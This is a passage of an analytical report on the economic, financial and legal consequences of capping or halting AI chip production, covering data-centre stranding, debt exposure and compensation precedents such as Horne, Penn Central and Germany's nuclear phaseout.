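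His argument is strongest if companies spend mainly to take customers from each other. If Amazon and Google each spend $10 billion trying to win the other's customers and neither succeeds, an agreement not to spend would save each of them $10 billion. But if the spending would let them serve new customers, the agreement would make them lose that business.

Current figures suggest that much of it serves new customers. Over the past year, AWS's share of the cloud market fell by three percentage points and Google's rose by three (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*), yet AWS's revenue still grew by 39%. Large businesses also seem to be adopting AI faster than Wenger expected. Amazon reports that Fortune 500 companies are spending nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, as they did a year ago, though it doesn't give the earlier amount.

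The spending also looks profitable so far. AWS's quarterly operating profit rose by $6.4 billion over the year, or about $26 billion at a yearly rate. If AWS accounted for 65% of Amazon's capital spending, as it did in the September quarter, it spent about $137 billion over the same period. The added profit is a pre-tax return of about 19% on that spending, and some of the equipment was not yet in use. Google Cloud's operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

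These profits depend on how long the chips stay useful. Alphabet spreads the cost of servers over six years, so if they became obsolete after three, its true costs would be much higher than it reports. Some of the demand also comes from companies racing to develop AI, including OpenAI and Meta, which are among AWS's new customers.

Meta fits Wenger's argument best. In the September quarter, its capital spending equalled 54% of its $64.6 billion in revenue (Meta, 2026). It has no large cloud business to help pay for its chips, and its new model, Muse, is expensive to run. If a cap restricted Google and OpenAI as much as Meta, Meta could spend less without falling further behind them.

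Stopping would be harder for some companies than Luria suggests. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases and has another $152 billion of obligations, mostly leases. Some of these commitments run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). A halt might release Alphabet from contracts for chips that nobody could legally make, but the company would still owe money for much of the rest.

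### Orders they could not fill

Just over 55% of Google Cloud's backlog, or about $308 billion, is due within two years. At its present rate, Google Cloud would bring in only $246 billion in that time. Under a halt, it would fall about $62 billion short even if it served only the customers in its backlog. Some of the backlog is for Google's own AI chips, which it now sells to other companies. Google could not fill those orders with cloud services.

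Under a freeze, Google could probably fill these orders. If its cloud business kept adding as much revenue as in the past year, it would bring in about $386 billion over two years. But Google would have to refuse some new customers.

More expensive AI chips would raise hyperscalers' costs, but cheaper memory would offset part of this. In July, Amazon raised its 2026 budget from $200 billion to $220 billion, mainly because memory prices had risen (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). A halt would probably reverse much of that increase. Cheaper PCs could also help Microsoft sell Windows.

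### Why OpenAI and Anthropic are different

Hyperscalers have other businesses to rely on, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI. Google's search, advertising and related services brought in three-quarters of Alphabet's revenue in the September quarter. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, provided 36% of Microsoft's, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

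AI developers' costs grow with their sales, because answering each user's question takes computing power. To triple its revenue with only 50% more chips, a developer would have to earn twice as much from each chip. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic on the expectation of rapid growth, so a cap that ended that growth would reduce their value by a larger percentage than Amazon's or Microsoft's.

Both companies also rent much of their computing power from hyperscalers that develop competing models. When a contract with Anthropic ended, Google could keep the chips for its own model, Gemini, or charge Anthropic far more. Anthropic might be unable to pass the higher cost on to its users. Jassy said on Amazon's October earnings call that he expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years, and with that many, users could leave a developer that raised its prices. Most of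 the scarcity rent would then go to the owners of the chips.

A ban on large training runs would give OpenAI and Anthropic some relief, because they could stop paying for ever larger runs and use the chips to serve customers. Wenger's argument about a wasteful race is more convincing for training than for cloud services, because a new model quickly loses its value when a rival releases a better one.

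The leaders would also lose some of their advantage. The technology analyst Dan Ives wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other developers would use the time to catch up. He added that China was not slowing. Roytburg notes that the Chinese developer Z.AI raised $5 billion that same weekend.

Ives was describing a voluntary slowdown. Under a worldwide cap, Meta could not simply buy more chips to overtake OpenAI. But catching up usually takes less computing power than leading, because followers can copy methods that already work. If governments set a ceiling on training, developers below it could keep improving until they caught up with the leaders. And if China refused to join, Z.AI could win customers from American developers that had run out of capacity.

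### What users would pay

The price of AI services depends on how fast demand grows relative to the number of chips and the work each chip can do. Better software can lower costs a great deal. Meta expects to cut the cost of running Muse to less than a tenth of its current level within a year, though a new model is usually easier to improve than an older one. Amazon says one of its tools cuts the cost of AI agents' tasks by 32% compared with similar tools using the same models.

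The following illustration shows the price of a given AI task after three years, with today's price set at 1. If chip output has been growing by 50% a year, about a third of all AI chips were made in the past year. Freezing output at that year's level would then double the number of chips in use over three years, assuming none wore out. Halving output would raise the number in use by 50%, while without a cap it would reach 3.4 times today's level. The illustration assumes that demand at today's prices triples every year and that its price elasticity is 1.

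| Work done per chip | No cap | Freeze | Half | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not improve | 8.0 | 13.5 | 18.0 | 27.0 |
| Doubles each year | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Triples each year | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

If the work done per chip tripled each year, AI would cost no more after a three-year halt than it does today. But users would still pay 3.4 times as much as they would have without the cap, because better software would have lowered prices even without it. Efficiency gains would offset the cap's effect only if scarcity made developers improve their models faster. At an elasticity of 2, users would pay 1.8 times as much under a halt as without a cap, and 1.3 times as much under a freeze.

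A ban on large training runs could lower prices further. If a third of all chips moved from training to serving users, the middle row's price under a halt would fall from 3.4 to about 2.3. A ban on research into more efficient models would instead raise prices towards those in the top row.

Not all users would see a higher price. Google's Gemini app has a billion users, most of whom pay nothing, and Google could limit how much they use it. Law firms and drug companies would probably keep buying AI at much higher prices, while students and small businesses, especially in poorer countries, would use less.

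### The benefits forgone

On the rough estimates in the example above, users would lose about $52 of value under a freeze and about $122 under a halt for every $100 they would have spent on AI in the third year. The loss can exceed their spending because many people value AI at more than they pay for it.

Forecasts of AI's economic effect vary widely. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about 0.7% over the same length of time. Suppose the gains arrived evenly and a cap delayed all of them by three years. With world GDP at about $120 trillion, the world would lose about 2.1% of GDP, or $2.5 trillion, a year on Goldman's estimate. On Acemoglu's, it would lose about 0.2%, or $240 billion, a year if his figure held worldwide.

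Both forecasts predate the models of 2026, so the benefits could be larger than predicted. But a cap would not delay all of these benefits, because businesses could keep finding uses for the models and chips they already had. If Wenger is right that most companies are years behind what AI can do, users would lose little at first, and their losses would grow as they caught up.

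## Which data centres would be stranded, and who would bear the loss?

A halt would make the chips already running in data centres more valuable, because no newer ones would arrive to compete with them. A finished building with power but no chips would lose value. A company that had not started building could cancel, but it would lose what it had spent on land, design and deposits, and might owe suppliers a fee.

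Economists call an asset stranded if it loses much of its value early because rules or markets change. Under a cap, the stranded assets would mostly be buildings, transformers and generators, which can last for decades.

### A one-gigawatt site

Epoch AI expected five data centres of at least one gigawatt each to open in 2026, according to Quartz (2026). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

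Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's Rubin chips at $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The site's 3,557 racks would cost $32.4 billion, at about $9.1 million each. That leaves $14.6 billion, or 31%, for the building, power and cooling.

Bernstein's figures for an earlier generation of chips are similar. Mechanical and electrical systems made up nearly a third of the cost, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Generators and turbines were about 6% of the total, transformers 5%, backup power 4% and cooling 4%.

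The table shows how a three-year halt would change the value of such a site. It rests on these assumptions:

- Without a cap, a chip earns 30% less each year, in line with the falling price of computing power. During the halt its earnings stay level, and afterwards they fall by 30% a year again.
- The owner requires a return of 10% a year. Space that has to wait three years for chips therefore loses 25% of its value.
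- The installed chips are new, and the owner has not paid for any that are missing.

| Change in value, billions of dollars | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 4 years | Chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site complete | +11.0 | +13.6 | +15.7 |
| Half filled | +3.7 | +5.0 | +6.0 |
| Empty | −3.6 | −3.6 | −3.6 |

Longer-lasting chips gain more because they are still working when the halt ends. Foxconn expects yearly hardware depreciation to be six times the site's $1.3 billion power bill. If that depreciation covers only the racks, it implies that they last just over four years. Alphabet assumes that its servers last six years.

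Older chips would gain less. If chips last three years and are already 18 months old when a three-year halt begins, they wear out halfway through it, and even a data centre that was full at the start then stands empty for the remaining 18 months.

The gains also depend on strong demand. If a ban on large training runs cut chips' earnings by a third, the complete site would lose between $0.4 billion and $3.5 billion.

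A permanent halt would be much worse for the owner of an empty site. If the owner recovered 30% of its costs by selling generators, transformers and land, it would lose about $10 billion. The owner of a complete site would be in the same position once the chips wore out.

### How much space would stand empty?

Nvidia's data-centre sales of $430 billion a year equal the cost of the racks for about 13 such sites. This is a low estimate of what the industry adds each year, because it excludes chips from Google, AMD and others, and because Nvidia receives only part of the price of each rack.

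Suppose developers are preparing enough data centre space for chip output to grow by 50% a year, the arbitrary rate used earlier. Over the next two years they would open about 49 gigawatts of capacity. The next table shows how much of that capacity would have chips if a cap began now and developers finished everything they had planned.

| Example cap | Gigawatts filled after two years | Gigawatts empty | Cost of the empty space |
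|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 26 | 23 | $330 billion |
| Half | 13 | 36 | $520 billion |
| Halt | 0 | 49 | $710 billion |

Under a freeze, chipmakers would still produce enough chips for 13 gigawatts a year, so the surplus data centre space would fill in less than two years if developers stopped starting new sites. If output were halved, filling it would take five and a half years. Both times would be longer if some of the new chips replaced old ones in existing buildings.

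Developers could avoid much of the cost by stopping work when they learned of the cap. A developer that had spent only a tenth of a site's building budget would have about $1.5 billion at risk, some of it in land it could sell. With two years' notice, developers could finish the sites they had begun and start few others, while their customers bought as many chips as possible before the deadline.

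### More than $3 trillion of commitments

Large technology companies had spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure by July 2026 (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*). They have promised to spend far more.

Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of future commitments at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in October, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Alphabet's commitments exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times the total a year earlier. Meta's exceed $800 billion, almost half of it for data-centre leases that have not started, some with payments spread over 30 years.

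The Wall Street Journal reached a similar total in August for nine companies, including Nvidia, AMD and SpaceX, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026). Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026) reported that the US Federal Reserve examined seven companies in November, including Nvidia and Broadcom. The Bank of England's figure is higher because it also includes debt the companies have already issued, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

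| Trillions of dollars | Leases not yet started | Purchases, guarantees and other commitments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, August | 1.2 | 1.9 | about 3 |
| Bloomberg, October | 1.3 | 1.9 | more than 3 |
| Federal Reserve, November | more than 1 | more than 2 | more than 3 |
| Bank of England, November | | | more than 4, with debt |

These totals cover many of the same contracts, so adding them would count those contracts more than once. They also include spending that has little to do with AI, such as Meta's on consumer devices and Alphabet's and Amazon's on content.

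The totals include future payments at face value. A 30-year lease at $1 billion a year adds $30 billion, but at an interest rate of 6% those payments are worth only about $14 billion today.

None of the four counts shows how much the companies could cancel. Leases, which make up about 40% of Bloomberg's total, would probably be the hardest to escape. A cap would make it illegal to produce the chips but not to rent the building, so a court might excuse Microsoft from a chip order and still make it pay rent on an empty building. The purchase commitments cover chips, but also energy and other equipment, which would remain legal.

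Some tenants with short leases could still bear losses if they left. Meta has agreed to rent Hyperion, a huge data centre in Louisiana, for four years from 2029, with an initial commitment of about $12.3 billion and options to extend the lease to 20 years. If it leaves before the 20 years are up, it has promised to cover losses to the project's bondholders. Meta considers this unlikely and records no liability for the promise. A halt in 2029 would give Meta much more reason to leave early and make it much more likely to have to pay under the guarantee.

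Oracle may have to keep paying for data centres after its customers leave. It has signed $260 billion of leases that have yet to start, nearly seven times the lease liabilities already on its balance sheet, according to 中财网's *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026). These leases run for 15 to 19 years, and Oracle has warned that its customers' contracts may not last as long. Microsoft has signed $329 billion of such leases, but its other businesses earn far more than Oracle's.

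### Who would pay for an empty building?

Developers often borrow to build data centres and use a lease from a large technology company to reassure lenders. Suppose a developer funds 10% of the $14.6 billion building with its own money, 10% with risky debt and 80% with safer bonds. In the example, three years without chips cost $3.6 billion.

If Microsoft has leased the whole building, it keeps paying the rent and bears nearly all the loss. If the building has no tenant, the developer and the holders of the riskier debt each lose their entire $1.5 billion, and holders of the safer bonds lose about $0.7 billion, or 6% of what they lent. The total loss is $3.6 billion in both cases.

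Lichtenberg lists the main holders of the riskier debt as high-yield bond funds, life insurers, private debt vehicles and business development companies (funds that lend mostly to medium-sized firms). Some of these holders are already under pressure. According to 第一财经's account of the Fed's report, prices of business development companies have fallen recently and investors have been withdrawing money from them, while the largest life insurers have unusually high debts relative to their capital.

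Pension funds could lose in several ways, because they often hold technology shares, corporate bonds and stakes in private debt funds. But a fund that spreads its investments around the world would lose only a small part of its money on empty data centres.

A neocloud such as CoreWeave typically borrows against its chips. A halt would make those chips better collateral and let CoreWeave charge new customers more. But it has already rented out much of its capacity on contracts lasting several years. If those contracts fix prices, its customers would get most of the benefit of scarce chips until the contracts end. CoreWeave would also have to pay rent on any building it had leased for chips that never arrived.

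Nvidia would share some of these losses through its guarantees. Chip designers often promise lenders that the chips securing a loan will keep a certain value, 第一财经 reports. If Nvidia guaranteed that a batch of chips would be worth $4 billion in three years, and they were then worth $3 billion, it would owe $1 billion. A halt would keep old chips valuable, so Nvidia would be less likely to owe such a payment. But a halt would also increase the chance that Nvidia has to pay on its guarantees of OpenAI's data-centre leases.

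### Electricity customers

A power company may build plants and lines for a data centre that then needs little electricity. If the data centre doesn't pay for them, regulators may let the company recover the cost from other customers.

In Louisiana, Entergy is building three gas plants for Meta's Hyperion data centre for about $3.2 billion. Meta's power contract lasts 15 years, but gas plants commonly run for 30. If Meta left after 15 years with half the cost unpaid, and Entergy's roughly 1.1 million customers in the state shared it equally, each would owe about $1,450. They might owe less, because the plants could supply other customers and the state would need fewer new ones.

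Some power companies have tried to protect their other customers. Since 2025, AEP Ohio has required large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they ask for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Under such a rule, the owner of an empty site would bear most of the cost during a three-year cap, as long as the owner stayed in business.

Households could also gain from a cap. Where data centres have pushed up electricity prices, having fewer of them would lower bills. Power plants built for data centres that end up empty could supply other customers.

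### Could the losses cause a financial crisis?

Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This debt's share of new investment-grade debt from non-financial companies rose from less than 6% to about 31%. The Fed estimates that more than $1.1 trillion of such public debt is outstanding, excluding private loans.

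The Bank of England expects hyperscalers alone to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Newswav reported that in December 2025 the Bank expected large technology companies to fund about half of their AI infrastructure spending with money from outside investors, mostly as debt.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that AI financing is deepening links across the global financial system, making stress in one area more likely to spread to others. It also describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it hard to see who would lose money. A chip designer may invest in both an AI developer and the neocloud that buys the designer's chips and rents them to that developer. If the developer stops paying rent, the chip designer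 loses a customer and part of both investments.

Lenders who can't tell which borrowers are safe may stop lending to all of them. A data centre with plenty of chips and customers could then have trouble renewing its loans because other data centres were empty.

The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private lenders and utilities. A 5% loss on that would be about $50 billion. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, which modelled a severe recession, 22 large banks had enough capital to absorb about $550 billion of losses. A cap would probably not bankrupt the big banks by itself, though it could make a recession harder for them.

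No one appears to have published results from a stress test of a sharp fall in AI investment. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, said in November that its staff had started to model AI scenarios, including one in which AI falls short of expectations. In December 2025 the Bank of England announced a stress test of private lending. A test built around disappointing AI would be an imperfect guide to the effects of a cap, because disappointing AI would lower the value of installed chips, while a cap could raise it.

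The Bank judges that the British financial system is resilient and says the recent swings in AI shares have had little effect on other markets. Its $4 trillion figure measures commitments and debts rather than expected losses. If 10% of that amount became worthless, the loss would be $400 billion, slightly less than the rise in Nvidia's market value on one day in August.

A cap could also slightly lower interest rates for other borrowers, such as governments and home buyers, if it led AI companies to borrow less. The Bank thinks that these companies' need for money may be pushing up rates worldwide.

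### How much does the American economy depend on data centres?

The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4% of GDP. The figure includes ordinary computers and software, and it doesn't subtract imported equipment, which adds nothing to American GDP. Furman also thought that electricity prices and interest rates would have been lower without the AI boom, which would have helped other industries grow.

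Growth depends on how much investment rises, so a freeze could end AI investment's contribution to growth even if companies kept spending as much as before. Suppose Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spend 80% of their $730 billion budget in the United States, and half of that pays for imports. The remaining $290 billion would be about 0.9% of a $32 trillion GDP.

The four companies' spending would add about 0.3 percentage points to US growth if it rose to $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald forecasts. It would add nothing if a freeze kept it level, and would subtract about 0.5 points if a halt cut it by 59%, as in the Amazon example.

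A halt would also eliminate about $320 billion of Nvidia's yearly gross profit. This larger loss equals 1% of US GDP, though official statistics may not record all of it as American. Together, the two losses would make US GDP about 1.9% smaller than without a cap. Taiwan and South Korea would each lose a larger share in the earlier examples, but the US loss would still be enough to stop its economy growing for most of a year.

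Falling share prices would reduce spending further. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November, though shares partly recovered the following week. Economists often assume that households spend about three cents less a year for each dollar they lose on shares. If American households bore the whole of a lasting $4 trillion loss, they would spend $120 billion less a year, or 0.4% of GDP.

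### Would a correction now be better than one later?

Wenger writes in Continuations that he prefers a managed fall in share prices now because a later fall could come after the "credit bubble" has become dangerous for the whole financial system.

The growth in commitments supports him. The nine companies in the Wall Street Journal's analysis had about four times as much in unstarted leases as they had disclosed a year earlier. If companies keep signing contracts at close to that rate, a crash in 2028 would affect far more lenders than one today.

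But a strict cap would certainly cause some losses, while a later crash might not happen. Suppose a cap now would destroy 10% of $3 trillion in commitments, or $300 billion. If commitments grow by 50% a year for two years, they reach $6.75 trillion, and a crash that destroyed 10% of them would cause $675 billion in losses. The cap would then reduce expected financial losses only if the chance of a crash without it were above 44%. If a later crash would destroy 20%, because weaker companies had borrowed by then, that threshold would fall to 22%.

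A cap could also be poorly managed. A sudden halt would leave every unfinished data centre without chips at the same time, which is close to the outcome Wenger wants to avoid. A freeze announced two years ahead would be much less disruptive. If preventing a credit crash were the only aim, regulators could make banks and insurers hold more capital against data-centre loans without limiting chips.

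Before the telecoms crash of 2001, companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable that then stayed unused for years. Many went bankrupt, but later internet companies used the cable cheaply. Empty data centre buildings could be equally useful after a temporary cap. 第一财经 reports that the Fed thinks investment in the current boom may soon be growing faster than it did in the telecoms boom.

Customer demand would be better evidence of the chance of a crash. If rents for older chips fell while new data centres stood half empty, construction would be outpacing demand, and Wenger's case would be stronger. If rents held up and AI developers could pay for computing power from sales rather than new investment, a cap would be more likely to cause losses than to prevent them.

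Regulators could collect data now on lenders' exposure to single customers, to estimate how far a crash might spread. If OpenAI alone were behind a large share of the leases at Oracle, CoreWeave and smaller developers, its failure could leave all of them short of money. Central banks could test the same lenders against a freeze in 2027 and a collapse in AI demand in 2029.

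## Would governments have to compensate, and what have past buyouts paid?

Governments could probably freeze or halve AI chip production without owing chipmakers much compensation. Most legal systems require payment when a government takes property, but often not when it only limits how owners may use it, as a production cap does. A halt is harder to judge because it could leave some equipment with almost no use. No court appears to have ruled on a chip quota, so the best guides are cases about other restricted industries.

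### Raisins and a railway station

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. The clearest recent example is a federal programme to keep raisin prices stable, which required growers to give a committee part of their crop free of charge, 47% in one season and 30% in the next. The committee sold or donated the raisins and returned any profit to the growers, but in one of those years there was none. The Horne family refused to hand over any raisins, and the government fined them the raisins' market value plus a penalty.

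In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), eight of the nine US Supreme Court justices agreed that requiring growers to hand over part of their raisin crop to the government was a taking. The Court accepted that a limit on production "may have the same economic impact on a grower", but said that American law treats the two differently. Limiting supply to support prices has been constitutional for nearly eighty years, according to Verdict's *Raisins, Regulations, and Politics in the Supreme Court* (2015).

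Whether the government owed compensation would therefore depend largely on the form of the chip quota. If the United States told Nvidia to sell 100,000 fewer B200s, the government would not automatically owe anything. If it let Nvidia make the chips and then seized them for a public reserve, it would owe their market value, or $3.2 billion at $32,000 each.

The government could not easily avoid compensation by demanding chips in return for a production licence. It made a similar argument in the raisin case, and the Court rejected it because selling raisins is not a special benefit granted by the state. But the Court distinguished raisins from pesticides, whose makers must disclose trade secrets to get a licence. A government that considered AI chips dangerous would probably compare them to pesticides.

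When a rule limits how owners can use their property, American courts decide whether the government owes compensation by applying a test from the US Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build a 50-storey office building above the station, and the city refused because the station was a protected landmark. The Court considered how much the rule cost the owner, how far it upset expectations on which the owner had invested, and the kind of government action involved. It ruled that the refusal was not a taking, so the city owed no compensation.

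A large loss does not by itself entitle an owner to compensation. In 1915 the US Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking in one district. A brickyard owner there said the ban cut the value of his land from about $800,000 to $60,000, a fall of more than 92%, but he received nothing. A halt would remove a similar share of Nvidia's revenue.

Courts also look at the whole property, not just the part a rule affects. Penn Central could still run its station at a profit, and under a cap Micron could still make ordinary memory. The owners' expectations would be harder to assess. Washington has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, so chip firms could hardly say they never expected regulation. But a firm that had built a factory with a federal grant for making advanced chips would have a better argument.

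Free, tradable permits would strengthen the government's case. New York let Penn Central transfer its unused building rights to nearby sites, and a lower court thought those rights alone might be fair compensation.

### Could a halt be a taking?

The closest American precedent for a halt came in October 1942, when the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping that their miners and equipment would go to copper mines and other essential work. It lifted the order in June 1945. The mine owners sued for compensation, and the government estimated that it could owe them $30 million to $60 million. The US Supreme Court ruled against the owners in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) because the government had neither used the mines nor taken possession of them.

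The US Supreme Court held that the government's seizure and operation of a coal mine in 1943 to prevent a strike was a taking, so the government had to pay. By the same reasoning, a government would have to pay if it took over an AI chip factory but might owe nothing if it closed a chip line.

The gold-mine case is weaker support for a halt in peacetime, because the Court stressed that temporary business losses were minor compared with the lives lost in the war. But in 2002 the Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking.

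A permanent halt would be riskier for the government, because a rule that leaves land with no economic use normally requires compensation. Equipment has weaker protection. In the raisin case, the US Supreme Court repeated an earlier warning that new rules can make movable property worthless. The owner of a machine for stacking high-bandwidth memory might therefore have no claim to compensation, even if the machine lost all its value.

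Nvidia would lose more profit from a cap than most firms, but it might have no claim to compensation. Under the quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, Taiwan would restrict TSMC rather than Nvidia, and the US Constitution does not bind Taiwan.

Even if Washington restricted a factory in Arizona, Nvidia would lose only its orders there. In the First World War, the US government requisitioned a steelmaker's whole output. Omnia, a customer, had a contract to buy some of that steel below the market price and sued for its lost profit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but not Omnia's contract, so it owed Omnia nothing.

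### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany has paid power companies for part of what they lost when it closed their nuclear plants early. A 2002 law limited how much more electricity each plant could produce before it had to close. In December 2010 a new government extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, parliament cancelled the extension and set closing dates.

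Germany's highest court ruled on the companies' complaints in December 2016. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the closures were not an expropriation, because neither the state nor anyone else acquired the plants. But even a limit on use must be proportionate, and the court found that the companies deserved a settlement for two kinds of loss:

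- Two companies could not use up their 2002 allowances before the new closing dates. The state had granted these allowances to make up for the original decision to end nuclear power, so the companies could rely on them.
- Some companies had invested in their plants between 8 December 2010 and 16 March 2011, when official policy encouraged them to do so.

The court did not require payment for the 12 cancelled years themselves, because parliament had granted them for political reasons and the companies had done nothing to earn them.

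Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 2020 that the first law compensating companies for the nuclear phaseout was inadequate. The government then negotiated a settlement of €2.428 billion, and the companies agreed to drop all their lawsuits, according to the German government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* reported that the rate for lost electricity was €33.22 per megawatt-hour. Cyprus Mail's *Germany to pay €2.6bn to close nuclear plants* (2021) reported that the money came from the general budget.

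These sums were far below the losses the companies claimed. E.ON had put its loss at €8.0 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim*, so it received about half a percent of that.

A court that followed the German approach would award little compensation for growth that a freeze prevented. It might award compensation for investments that the government had encouraged shortly before reversing its policy. If 30% of TSMC's capital spending is for AI chips, three months of that AI spending at the present rate comes to about $4 billion, and TSMC could use much of the equipment for other chips.

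The German ruling also suggests a risk in setting quotas. If a government promised TSMC three years of production under a freeze but switched to a halt after one year, TSMC could argue that it had relied on the other two, as the power companies had relied on their 2002 allowances.

ASML would find it hard to claim compensation. A cap would leave it free to make and sell its machines, and the German court said the constitution does not generally protect companies from rules that reduce their market opportunities.

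### The Dutch coal ban

The Netherlands refused to pay compensation for a similar policy and has won in court so far. In December 2019 it banned the use of coal to produce electricity, starting in 2025 for the oldest plants and 2030 for the most modern. RWE and Uniper had opened new coal plants in 2015 and 2016, expecting to run them for about 40 years. RWE claimed €1.4 billion and Uniper €1 billion, according to DutchNews.nl (2022), although BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that Uniper had never disclosed its figure.

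In November 2022 the district court in The Hague dismissed the claims. According to IISD's *Dutch court denies compensation to RWE and Uniper*, the court found the ban proportionate and said the owners should have foreseen it. The companies appealed.

In June 2025 the Hague Court of Appeal (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025) also ruled for the state in a case over RWE's older Amer plant. It applied the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's. Under the convention, a government normally has to compensate someone it deprives of property. If it only regulates the property's use, the lack of compensation is just one factor in deciding whether the balance is fair.

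The court's test for deprivation was whether the owner kept some economic interest in the business or some sensible use for it. By the time the ban took effect, the Amer plant ran entirely on biomass, so RWE still had a use for it. RWE said it would have to close the plant when its biomass subsidy ended in 2027, but the judges blamed that mainly on the end of the subsidy.

On the same day, the court also rejected Uniper's claim for its modern plant near Rotterdam. The ban would prevent the plant from burning coal for about 26 of its expected 40 years.

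In these cases, governments seem to have given companies advance notice instead of money. The Dutch minister told parliament that the transition periods were compensation in kind. He added that without another way to run the plants, the ban would become a closure law and, in a sense, expropriation. But Vattenfall's Hemweg plant had to stop burning coal within weeks, and the government paid the company €52.5 million.

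With a few years' notice, TSMC could recover much of the cost of its machines before a halt took effect. A halt would most resemble the minister's closure law in the case of HBM stacking lines.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's constitution protects property. Under the Constitutional Court's "special sacrifice" rule, the state must compensate owners if a measure for the public good burdens them beyond what society can expect of owners generally. Most of the court's decisions applying the rule concern land, such as private lots that the public uses as roads. TSMC could argue that a cap burdens one or two companies for the benefit of the whole world. The government could answer that TSMC kept its factories and could use the same machines to make chips for Apple.

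The text of South Korea's constitution is more generous. Article 23 requires just compensation when the state expropriates, uses or even just restricts private property out of public necessity. In 1998 the Constitutional Court applied similar reasoning to the green belts around cities. It accepted a ban on building there but held that parliament must provide compensation for owners who could no longer use their land for its existing purpose or for anything else.

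The court has been less generous to businesses. In 2016 the government in Seoul closed the Kaesong industrial park in North Korea, where more than 120 South Korean firms had factories, after the North tested a nuclear weapon and launched a rocket. The firms sued, and in 2022 the court ruled unanimously against them. It regarded their losses as the result of a change in business conditions, for which the constitution does not require compensation. The government had already given them several hundred billion won in support.

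The same answer would probably apply to SK Hynix and Samsung if a cap prevented them from selling HBM. They would be even less likely to be compensated for losses on ordinary memory, which no law would restrict.

### Could foreign owners use investment treaties?

Many treaties let investors from one country bring claims against another country's government before international arbitrators. Investors can usually claim for measures that amount to expropriation and for unfair treatment, such as breaking a specific promise. A foreign shareholder could therefore have a claim even if the company had none in its own country's courts.

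Vattenfall, which belongs to the Swedish state, brought a claim against Germany under the Energy Charter Treaty alongside its German lawsuit. It claimed about €4.6 billion in 2012, according to Wilhelm and Grittmann (2016). It received €1.425 billion in the settlement, about 31% of that claim.

RWE and Uniper filed treaty claims against the Netherlands in 2021, but neither claim led to an award. Uniper withdrew in December 2022. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in July 2023 that EU law leaves no valid basis for such arbitration between an EU investor and an EU state, and RWE withdrew that October. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Klimaat en Energie* (2023), a letter from the Dutch climate minister to parliament, also explains that the German ruling could not end the cases by itself, because arbitrators decide on their own jurisdiction.

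South Korea is more exposed to compensation claims than Taiwan. Its trade agreement with the United States lets investors bring claims against governments, and foreign investors own a large part of SK Hynix and Samsung. In 2023 arbitrators awarded the American fund Elliott about $54 million under this agreement, over the government's role in a merger of two Samsung affiliates. South Korea has challenged the award in court. Korean owners could use the same agreement against the United States if a cap closed production lines at Samsung's plant in Texas.

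The United States and Taiwan have no comparable treaty, so TSMC's American shareholders would have to rely on Taiwanese law.

Such a case would still be hard to win. Under the US–Korea agreement, fair rules that protect public welfare count as expropriation only in rare circumstances. In 2016 arbitrators rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over its rules on cigarette packets. A cap that applied equally to every company would be easier to defend than one that let a government favour its own chipmaker.

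### Paying farmers to grow less

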